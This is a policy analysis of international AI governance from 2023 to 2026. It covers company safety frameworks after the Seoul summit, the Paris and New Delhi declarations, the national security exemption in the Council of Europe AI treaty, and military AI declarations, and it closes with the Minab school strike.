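
Each company was to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. The company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed them. The company would also assign responsibility for safety internally and publicly explain any later change of approach. If it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

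The companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. They would share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but no international body was to receive the test results. An American company could therefore tell the US government about a worrying test and give the South Korean and British governments, which had announced the promises, only what it told the public.

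Such promises already warranted caution. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let British government testers examine models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded as the deadline passed that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept their promises. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, had signed just before the Paris summit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. The eight that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung,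 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the three Chinese signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight and points out that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies.

Twelve out of twenty is a decent result for a promise that nobody could enforce. But several companies had begun publishing such documents in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so some of the twelve were only promising to continue what they were already doing.

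The contents of the frameworks are harder to judge. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives the supporting passages and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest total, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

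Those numbers look worse than they are. Stelling and her colleagues accept that a young industry will do badly against the practices of nuclear engineers. They also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and scoring involves judgement. It is fairer to compare a company with what other AI companies have already written down. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

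Some of the findings matter whatever one thinks of the scoring, because they concern things that the companies promised in Seoul.

| What the companies promised in Seoul | What the SaferAI researchers found |
|---|---|
| Thresholds that it is possible to assess | Thresholds that often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with nothing to measure |
| No development or deployment if the risk stays too high | Phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause |
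| Clear roles and responsibilities | Often no indication of who makes the final decision; seven of twelve scored zero on internal audit |
| Public reasons for any change | Some weaker commitments in later versions, without clear justification |

Several companies measure their risks against those of competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without any of them breaking its own framework.

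The promise to stop has since weakened. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded companies in six areas of safety. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its grades rely on expert opinion more than a checklist would. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The reviewers failed xAI and Mistral, which had both signed in Seoul, and DeepSeek, which had not. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. All four had signed the Seoul text, DeepMind through Google.

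The reviewers also named the industry's turn to military AI as an emerging source of harm. The Seoul commitments do not exempt military customers, so a company's framework should in principle cover a frontier model it sells to an army. But the public would have to rely on the company or its home government to find out whether the framework covered that model.

Yet the commitments, or at least the idea behind them, have had some effect in law. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the EU, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. Defenders of soft law hope that voluntary commitments will harden in this way, but the change came through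 domestic and EU legislation, and nobody knows how much the Seoul summit contributed. Legal force also gives lawyers an incentive to keep the frameworks vague.

### Paris

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and invited far more people, which partly answered the complaint about the Bletchley guest list. Before the summit, IEU Monitoring (2025) reported plans for almost 100 countries and over a thousand representatives of companies and civil society. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a preparatory group on governance had met for seven months and included ten civil-society organisations, seven technology companies, six international organisations and 29 states. Its task was to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needed.

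The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) also had a new focus, giving priority to access for poorer countries, open and trustworthy AI, competitive markets, jobs, and the environment. Nine countries started a programme to support AI in the public interest. Others were to jointly study AI's energy use and its effects on work.

The word "risks" appears once in the French text, in a promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. The participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for strengthening cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not repeat the warnings.

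A footnote to the title of the Paris declaration states that, in line with the approach of earlier summits, the declaration concerns only civilian applications of AI. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul had not written this down. If they all shared that understanding, the footnote is good evidence that the Bletchley declaration was also meant to cover only civilian AI. It also removed the ambiguity that might have let a critic apply the Bletchley declaration to a defence ministry. Oddly, the Paris text still calls for reflection on respect for international humanitarian law, which is the law of armed conflict.

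The Élysée lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India endorsed the text, but the United States and Britain did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, all Bletchley signatories, are also missing from the list. News reports gave other totals, such as the 64 in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, perhaps because the list in one English version of the text also includes non-state bodies.

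Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States did not immediately explain its decision. But Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. Governments also endorsed a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel in the declaration, and twice invoked "international frameworks". An administration suspicious of global rules could object to all of this even if it had no secrets to protect.

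Britain's explanation was more puzzling. The prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its "national interest". The government added that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Governments usually invoke national security to keep a subject out of a text, but Britain objected that this text covered national security too little. The footnote alone did not prevent the declaration from covering it, because a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers is not a military user. Britain may have wanted the kind of warning it had obtained at Bletchley.

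A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration without insisting on such a warning, even though the text contains less about both governance and national security than the Paris declaration. This makes Britain's explanation of its position in Paris harder to believe. Either it had lowered its expectations since then, or other considerations, such as its relations with Washington, had mattered more in Paris than it said.

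### New Delhi

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised the declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. Early reports gave smaller numbers because endorsements were still coming in. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 three days later.

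The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the New Delhi text. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse this one. The number of African countries endorsing rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi.

Governments agreed to very little in the declaration. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it, and it contains nothing about armed forces or the thresholds discussed in Seoul. The nearest thing to a warning is a remark that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful projects and several sets of principles, which is about the weakest way to acknowledge them.

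This also helps to explain why Washington and London accepted the New Delhi text after refusing the one in Paris. The New Delhi text omits the Paris references to the UN panel and dialogue, human rights and international law. It refers to "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures" instead of respect for international frameworks. Neither government needed to change its policy to endorse it.

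The declaration was diluted more than a week before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a restricted paper dated 10 February, contains a draft almost identical to the final text apart from corrections of grammar. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration came out a day later than expected, but the delay added nothing of substance. The February draft was already a "revised" version, so any bargaining over risk took place earlier and out of public view.

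Companies also made new voluntary promises, including one to share evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Governments that worry about jobs could use this evidence. But in Seoul the companies had promised to stop building a model they could not make safe.

### What happened to the original purpose

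One reading of these 27 months is that the summits lost their purpose. Britain started them so that governments could address the dangers of frontier AI together. The Seoul ministers named particular abilities and planned thresholds, and then the work stopped. By July 2026 companies were also weakening their own promises, while their models kept improving. On this view, the New Delhi summit was mainly an investment event that also produced a communiqué. Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

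The other reading starts with the countries that were not at Bletchley. A country without a frontier company gains little from discussing thresholds it cannot set or enforce, but it may badly want cheaper computing power and training for its officials. Such countries need a reason to attend the meetings if they are ever to support rules on dangerous models. Many people had hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. They saw access as the summits' purpose all along and regarded severe risk as a preoccupation of the first host.

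The texts give little support to the idea that new members forced the warnings out, although the agenda did widen along with the membership. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia all accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, alongside a paragraph on helping developing countries. The host also changed each time, and a new US government took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Four summits are too few to separate these causes with much confidence, but the simplest explanation is that later hosts wanted to discuss other subjects and the United States no longer wanted the warnings.

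The trade was also a poor one for the summits in particular. Governments can hold a discussion open to every country at the UN, whereas a summit host can invite a few countries and keep them to one difficult subject. The hosts in Seoul had tried to do both, with a small session for leaders and a larger one for ministers. A similar arrangement could give poorer countries the discussion of access that they want, while the governments that regulate frontier companies meet separately to try to agree on thresholds.

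The participants at Bletchley and in Seoul stated in their declarations when or where they would next meet. The New Delhi declaration has no such line, but Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

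## The Council of Europe's AI treaty and its closed drafting group

While Britain and South Korea were collecting endorsements for summit declarations, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was drafting a treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on the subject. The Council is separate from the European Union, although every EU country is a member. States outside Europe can also join the treaty.

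### From a study group to a signing ceremony

The Council had written international law about computers before, notably the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers, where each member government has a seat, set up a temporary committee to study whether AI needed a treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the negotiations, reports that this committee recommended a binding text in 2020 and published a list of possible elements in December 2021. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence replaced the temporary committee in January 2022 and in June received a mandate to negotiate.

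Only member states could vote. Eleven other states took part as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, but not China, India or Russia. ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) gives November 2023 as the deadline for a draft.

Meanwhile, the EU was writing its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that contradicted it. Hoxtell reports that officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began only the following spring. Negotiators finished in March 2024, four months late, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May. The United States, Britain, the EU and seven other states signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

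### What a party must do

The treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published in English and French, applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must make sure that their use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Some of the duties are fairly concrete:

- A party must ensure that authorities document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. The people affected must be able to learn enough to contest a decision, and to complain.
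- It must have a process for assessing, monitoring and recording risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate".
- It must consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it finds incompatible with human rights.
- It must give an independent body the power to oversee all this, and report to the other parties within two years and periodically after that.

Most of these duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough may leave them unchanged. The treaty applies existing human rights to AI, and the Council of Europe (2024) states in an explanatory report that the treaty is not intended to create new ones. The treaty has no court or inspectors of its own, though Hoxtell expects the European Court of Human Rights to consult it when interpreting existing rights. The parties will meet in a conference to exchange information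 and settle disputes amicably.

The treaty has no rules about biological weapons or loss of human control, the subjects that had worried governments at Bletchley. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights, so it would hardly apply to a frontier model still in the laboratory. Parties must exchange information about serious risks to human rights and democracy, including risks found in research, but only "as appropriate", which each party judges for itself. This is the closest the treaty comes to the summits' agenda.

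### How the observers were shut out

Civil society groups had attended every meeting of the first committee. Around the start of 2023, the second committee moved the drafting to a group that only states could attend. Observers could still attend the plenary sessions but could no longer watch delegates settle the wording.

On 24 January 2023, Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, published on Verfassungsblog, that the decision conflicted with the committee's terms of reference. Hoxtell later agreed. The three attributed the decision to the urging of "non-Member States", which they did not name.

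The claim that the United States was responsible comes from anonymous sources. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes a report by the news site Euractiv that the exclusion followed a US request "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". According to Euractiv, the committee never formally decided the matter, but the Council's secretariat wrote the American proposal into the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it. Euractiv's sources said that the United States had pressured the secretariat, which badly wanted an American signature on the treaty.

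Hoxtell's seven interviewees, also anonymous, complicate this account. Citing a Commission official and a civil society representative, the study reports that the Commission first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with the United States and Britain. The Commission official had an obvious interest in remembering it that way. Still, it seems likely that the United States wanted closed drafting and that several European governments willingly agreed.

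Officials said a closed group would work faster and let states speak more candidly, because leaks of their positions had been complicating the talks. The leaks were real, and governments have ordinary bargaining reasons to want such privacy. Statewatch soon published the first draft, which was marked "restricted", along with comments that states, companies and campaigners had submitted by September 2022.

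These documents are better evidence than the reports about them. Statewatch wrote that the first draft covered only AI in the public sector, but Article 4 of the draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), covers AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch's account of the British comments was better supported. Officials had written the comments while Britain was between governments and, unlike several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover companies.

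The committee published later drafts itself. In the explanatory report, the Council counts 68 representatives of civil society and industry as "participating in the negotiations". They did participate in the plenary sessions, but Hoxtell found that the drafting group's papers were classified, so observers could not consult their own members about them, and that observers had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) opens with a note that the organisation, an official observer, had relied solely on public documents. Companies were also outside the drafting group, but they seem to have minded less, since they could see early on that the treaty would require little of them.

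### The national security wording, draft by draft

The first draft exempted national defence but not national security. A government could cite national security only to limit certain rights of people affected by AI, such as the right to have a human review a decision, and only where this was "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) was similar, but it allowed such limits for "a legitimate public interest" instead of national security.

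The chair then tried another approach. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) lists defence and security among the grounds on which a state could make exceptions to the treaty's principles, instead of exempting them in the article on scope. A state could make these exceptions only if its domestic law and international obligations already allowed them. The committee had not yet discussed this proposal.

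By December the chair's approach had been dropped. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that month contains four alternative clauses on national security, with no indication of which government wanted which.

| Version | How close must the link to security be? | What condition applies? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, option A | Use of AI "to protect essential national security interests", including by foreign intelligence | Exempt "if" the activity respects international law and democratic institutions |
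| December 2023, option A2 | Activities that "seek to protect" an essential interest | Exempt "if" the activity respects international law |
| December 2023, option B | Whatever measures the state "determines are necessary" | Measures must be consistent with international law |
| December 2023, option C | Activities "necessary to protect essential national security interests" | Exempt "if" the activity respects international law |
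| Final text, May 2024 | Activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | "with the understanding that" the activity respects international law and democratic institutions |

Option B would have let each state judge for itself what was necessary, and option C would have been the hardest to abuse. The final text requires the loosest link of the five between an activity and a national security interest. The activity need not be necessary, the interest need not be essential, and "related to" could cover much office work.

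The small change from "if" to "with the understanding that" may be the most important one. Under "if", a government that used AI for unlawful surveillance would lose the exemption for that activity, and the treaty's duties would apply to it. The final phrase reads more like an assumption the parties share, so a government could argue that the exemption survives even when the assumption is false. The European Commission (2025) wrote in a proposal to EU governments that such activities "must be, in any case," consistent with human rights law. But that duty already exists under other treaties, and it is unclear what breaking it would mean under this one.

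Hoxtell describes the phrase as a victory for civil society. It was a victory compared with an exemption with no condition, and it restored the mention of democratic institutions, which only option A had contained in December. But the condition was weaker than those in three of the four December clauses.

### Who wanted the exemption

Hoxtell reports that the United States, which had the largest intelligence services in the room, opposed this exemption. American negotiators argued that if the treaty covered national security, states that abuse human rights, such as China, would be unable to join without accepting limits on their security services. They also thought that democracies hoping to set a global standard should not excuse themselves on security grounds. The EU refused to include national security, and the United States eventually gave in. The EU's member governments regard national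 security as their own business and never gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate about it.

This account of the American position rests on two interviews, one with a government participant and one with a civil society representative. The position may also have been convenient, since a government that expects others to block a proposal can support it at no risk. If the account is right, European voters who disliked the exemption should have complained to their own governments. But the drafting was closed, and voters could not have learned this from the published drafts. Hoxtell's study appeared in November 2025, over a year after the treaty opened for signature.

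### What is exempt and what remains

Under the final Article 3, a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security, though it may choose to. The exemption applies to these activities regardless of who carries them out, so it also covers a contractor working for an intelligence service.

According to the Council's explanatory report, the treaty covers a system with both security and other uses insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake. The report is meant to help readers understand the treaty and is not binding. The treaty does not define national security, and no outside body decides whether a government has invoked it properly.

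Exempt agencies are still bound by other human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, requires surveillance to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. But the exemption frees an agency from the treaty's duties to document its systems, assess their risks, tell people enough to contest a decision, and answer to independent overseers. A party also need not disclose how often it relies on the exemption, because its periodic reports cover only what it does to apply the treaty. Without the information these duties would produce, a person whose privacy an agency has violated may have little chance of finding out.

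The exclusion for national defence is simpler and unconditional: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. They note in the explanatory report that other international law still covers military AI.

### The same exemption in the EU AI Act

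The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, excluded military purposes but did not mention national security. Hoxtell recounts that member governments insisted on adding a national security exclusion. Under Article 2(3) of the final Act, the law does not apply to AI systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes.

That word makes the Act's exemption narrower than the treaty's, because an activity can be "related to" national security and also serve other purposes. But the Act gives less protection in another respect, because Article 2(3) contains no condition about human rights or democratic institutions, though other European law may supply one. The Act also treats defence and national security alike, whereas under the treaty a state may volunteer to apply the rules to its intelligence services.

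Suppose a company sells a government a model that scores travellers by how suspicious their journeys look. The border agency uses it to decide whom to question about smuggling. An intelligence service uses the same model to look for foreign spies.

Under the treaty, the border agency must have the model's risks assessed and documented, and must let travellers it turns away learn enough to challenge the decision. The intelligence service has none of these duties, although it uses the same model on the same travellers and perhaps makes the same errors. If the model unfairly flags people from one country as suspicious, the border agency may discover this through its assessment, but the treaty doesn't require the intelligence service to check.

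The case is harder when the two agencies cooperate. If the intelligence service flags a traveller and the border agency refuses entry, the refusal is arguably "related to" national security, so the border agency could decline to explain it. On the narrower reading in the explanatory report, the treaty would still cover the agency's routine screening, but the traveller cannot see whether a routine score or a secret flag led to the refusal. As agencies share information more widely, a government can plausibly claim the exemption for more decisions.

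The AI Act would probably do better in this case. The border agency also uses the model, so the company has not sold it exclusively for national security and must meet the Act's requirements for the product. The intelligence service's own use would remain exempt, but it would at least be using a model that had been checked.

### Private companies

Until mid-2023, the published drafts covered companies as well as governments. The United States could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, and Britain, Canada and Japan supported the US position. The Biden administration had some legal authority over federal agencies, but Congress had passed no general AI law that the administration could apply to companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out.

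Under the compromise, every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures can include voluntary ones. Each party must declare its choice by the time it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

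Companies build almost all frontier AI, so this choice matters at least as much as the national security exemption. A country could satisfy the treaty with a voluntary code much like the promises companies made in Seoul.

### Whether a stronger treaty was possible

Critics thought the compromises had gone too far. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes had wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because facial surveillance introduced on security grounds tends to spread to ordinary uses. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that the exemption could become a blanket cover for violating rights. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the treaty's principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians,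 warmly welcomed the finished draft and added that it had always wanted such a treaty to cover private companies.

Defenders of the treaty usually reply that the United States would not have joined a stricter one, and perhaps neither would Britain, Canada or Japan. Germany, France and several other EU countries also preferred a modest treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. They could accept a modest treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway.

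This reply is convincing on companies. American negotiators could not promise what Congress had not authorised, and an all-European treaty would have added little to the AI Act for most of its members. The reply fails on national security if Hoxtell's interviewees are right that the Americans asked for more coverage and the Europeans refused. The United States apparently wanted the closed drafting group, but nobody has shown that it would have left the talks without one.

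Civil society gained some influence through its limited access, and Hoxtell credits it with the requirement to assess AI's impact on human rights and with several passages in the explanatory report. Nobody knows how much more it would have gained from a seat in the drafting group, where states with votes and strong views would still have outnumbered it.

### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three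 of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

The signatories outside Europe are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Hoxtell considers US ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. So far, the European negotiators have accepted a weaker rule on companies in exchange for an American signature that creates almost no obligations. Any party can limit the loss by following Norway and applying the full set of principles to companies.

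Once the treaty enters into force, its first parties will have twelve months to agree by consensus on rules of procedure for their conference. The conference will also decide the form of the parties' reports, which will determine how much governments have to disclose about the AI systems the treaty covers.

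## Voluntary declarations on military AI

The Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence, and the Paris summit declaration covers only civilian AI. States have dealt with military AI separately, through non-binding declarations and General Assembly resolutions. These cover software that recommends targets as well as the autonomous weapons that states discuss in Geneva, and the American declaration extends even to payroll systems.

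Two efforts began in The Hague in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Participants issued a joint text, and the United States presented its own.

### The American declaration

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) go through the ten measures in the US declaration of the same name. Of the two, only Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. Jenks advises the US Army's top lawyer on the law of war.

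A state that endorses the declaration agrees that it should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that it uses military AI lawfully. It should give each system a well-defined use, test it rigorously throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of the most consequential systems. People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without questioning it.

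The drafters took care not to expose military secrets. A state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit a system's data sources, design and documentation. Steene and Jenks explain that no one outside that state's defence establishment needs to be able to understand or audit them.

The declaration also added little to existing Pentagon policy. The drafters took the measure on unintended bias from the Pentagon's ethical principles, and a Pentagon directive already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons. The United States' aim was to get other armed forces to adopt similar rules.

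Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. Three weeks later, a Pentagon news report, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), gave the number as 47. By March 2024 it was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At their inaugural plenary meeting that month, the endorsing states planned three working groups.

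### Three summits, and fewer signatures

The REAIM (2023) Call to Action, the joint text from The Hague, is modest. The participants conceded that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do to warfare. They also warned that an army could fall behind by adopting AI too slowly, or cause accidental harm by adopting it before testing it properly. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported complaints from human rights experts and academics that the text was not binding and did not address dangers such as AI-guided drones.

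The United States and China both endorsed the REAIM Summit's call to action. Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra put the total at more than 60 countries in his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 endorsing countries a month later, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

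More than 90 states sent representatives to the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and 61 supported its Blueprint for Action, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States endorsed the Blueprint and China did not, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military*. The text, reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), added a sentence on keeping "human control and involvement" in decisions about using nuclear weapons. That sentence is probably not the only reason China refused, because China accepted a similar statement with the United States two months later.

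The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published later that month, gives the number as 40, and the undated list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. The list includes the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States or China.

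The texts became more specific as support fell.

| Text | Legal review | Testing | Training | Human responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US declaration, 2023 | "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | "appropriate and rigorous", throughout a system's life | Enough to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias | Use within a responsible human chain of command |
| The Hague, 2023 | Not mentioned | A warning about adopting AI without enough of it | Needed so that users understand the systems | Endorsers "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible |
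| Seoul, 2024 | States should develop procedures | A subject for further discussion | A subject for further discussion | It "can never be transferred to machines" |
| A Coruña, 2026 | "Conduct legal reviews" | "Promote robust testing", linked to defined uses | A structured phase before operational use | States and individuals remain accountable |

The verbs in the last row, from "conduct" to "ensure", are weaker than they look because the REAIM (2026) Pathways to Action introduces them with the words "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable". The endorsers also left out the Seoul text's sentence on nuclear weapons. RSIS, a Singapore research school, notes that they took up only two of the five main recommendations from REAIM's expert commission. The three they omitted were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

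The more specific wording of the A Coruña text probably does not explain the American refusal, because the text asks for little that the United States had not already written into its own declaration. The hesitant delegates quoted in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) spoke of tension between the United States and its European allies, and of uncertainty about where it would lead. None is quoted objecting to a particular clause.

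### The votes in the General Assembly

South Korea and the Netherlands also took the subject to the General Assembly, which first considered it in 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In the First Committee that year, 165 states voted for their resolution, only Russia and North Korea voted against, and six abstained, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

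A second resolution passed the committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. Support had hardly changed, but the United States had switched to voting against the text, alongside Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5. The United States had therefore turned against multilateral texts on military AI after a change of president and at least three months before A Coruña.

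The resolutions have mostly produced consultations. The first led to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), in which the Secretary-General summarised the views states had submitted. The second set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026) describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first such gathering under UN auspices. According to the mandate quoted by UNODA, UNODA staff were to give the First Committee a "written factual summary".

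The Assembly used much stronger language in a separate 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons, which "demanded" that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that include AI. The United Nations record shows 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and RSIS notes that every other nuclear-armed state abstained. The United States had accepted the same principle in Seoul a year earlier, but that text made no demands.

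### Why armed forces can accept these texts

None of the declarations requires states to report to anyone abroad, provides for inspections, or attaches a consequence to a breach. The American declaration comes closest to a reporting duty with a promise to "release appropriate information" about how a state carries out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. The A Coruña text recommends "mechanisms for incident reporting", but lists them among the national measures and names no foreign or international recipient. It also recommends that states share information with each other on their policies and methods of review, "where consistent with national security".

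An army therefore risks almost no exposure by endorsing them. It can also ignore them with little fear that anyone will find out.

Defenders of the declarations expect them to work by encouraging states to share practices. Steene and Jenks call the American text "only a first step" and expect further progress from the meetings at which endorsing states exchange lessons. This could help even without inspections, because armies have their own reasons to want reliable systems. A program that mistakes a clinic for a barracks wastes missiles and discredits the army that fired them. An army that has never written a test procedure for AI can save years by borrowing one. RSIS adds that middle powers started REAIM and could continue it without the United States or China, but it thinks future summits should work on putting the principles into practice.

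The argument is weaker where caution takes time, because an army whose people check each target carefully may be slower than a rival's. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether the declarations have changed any army's behaviour, since the evidence would be in documents that no state has promised to publish.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, about three weeks after the A Coruña summit. That day a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) puts it at no fewer than 175.

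US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the system helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. O'Connor reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

On 7 March, President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting a site next to the school, and ProPublica pointed out that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A US official soon told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

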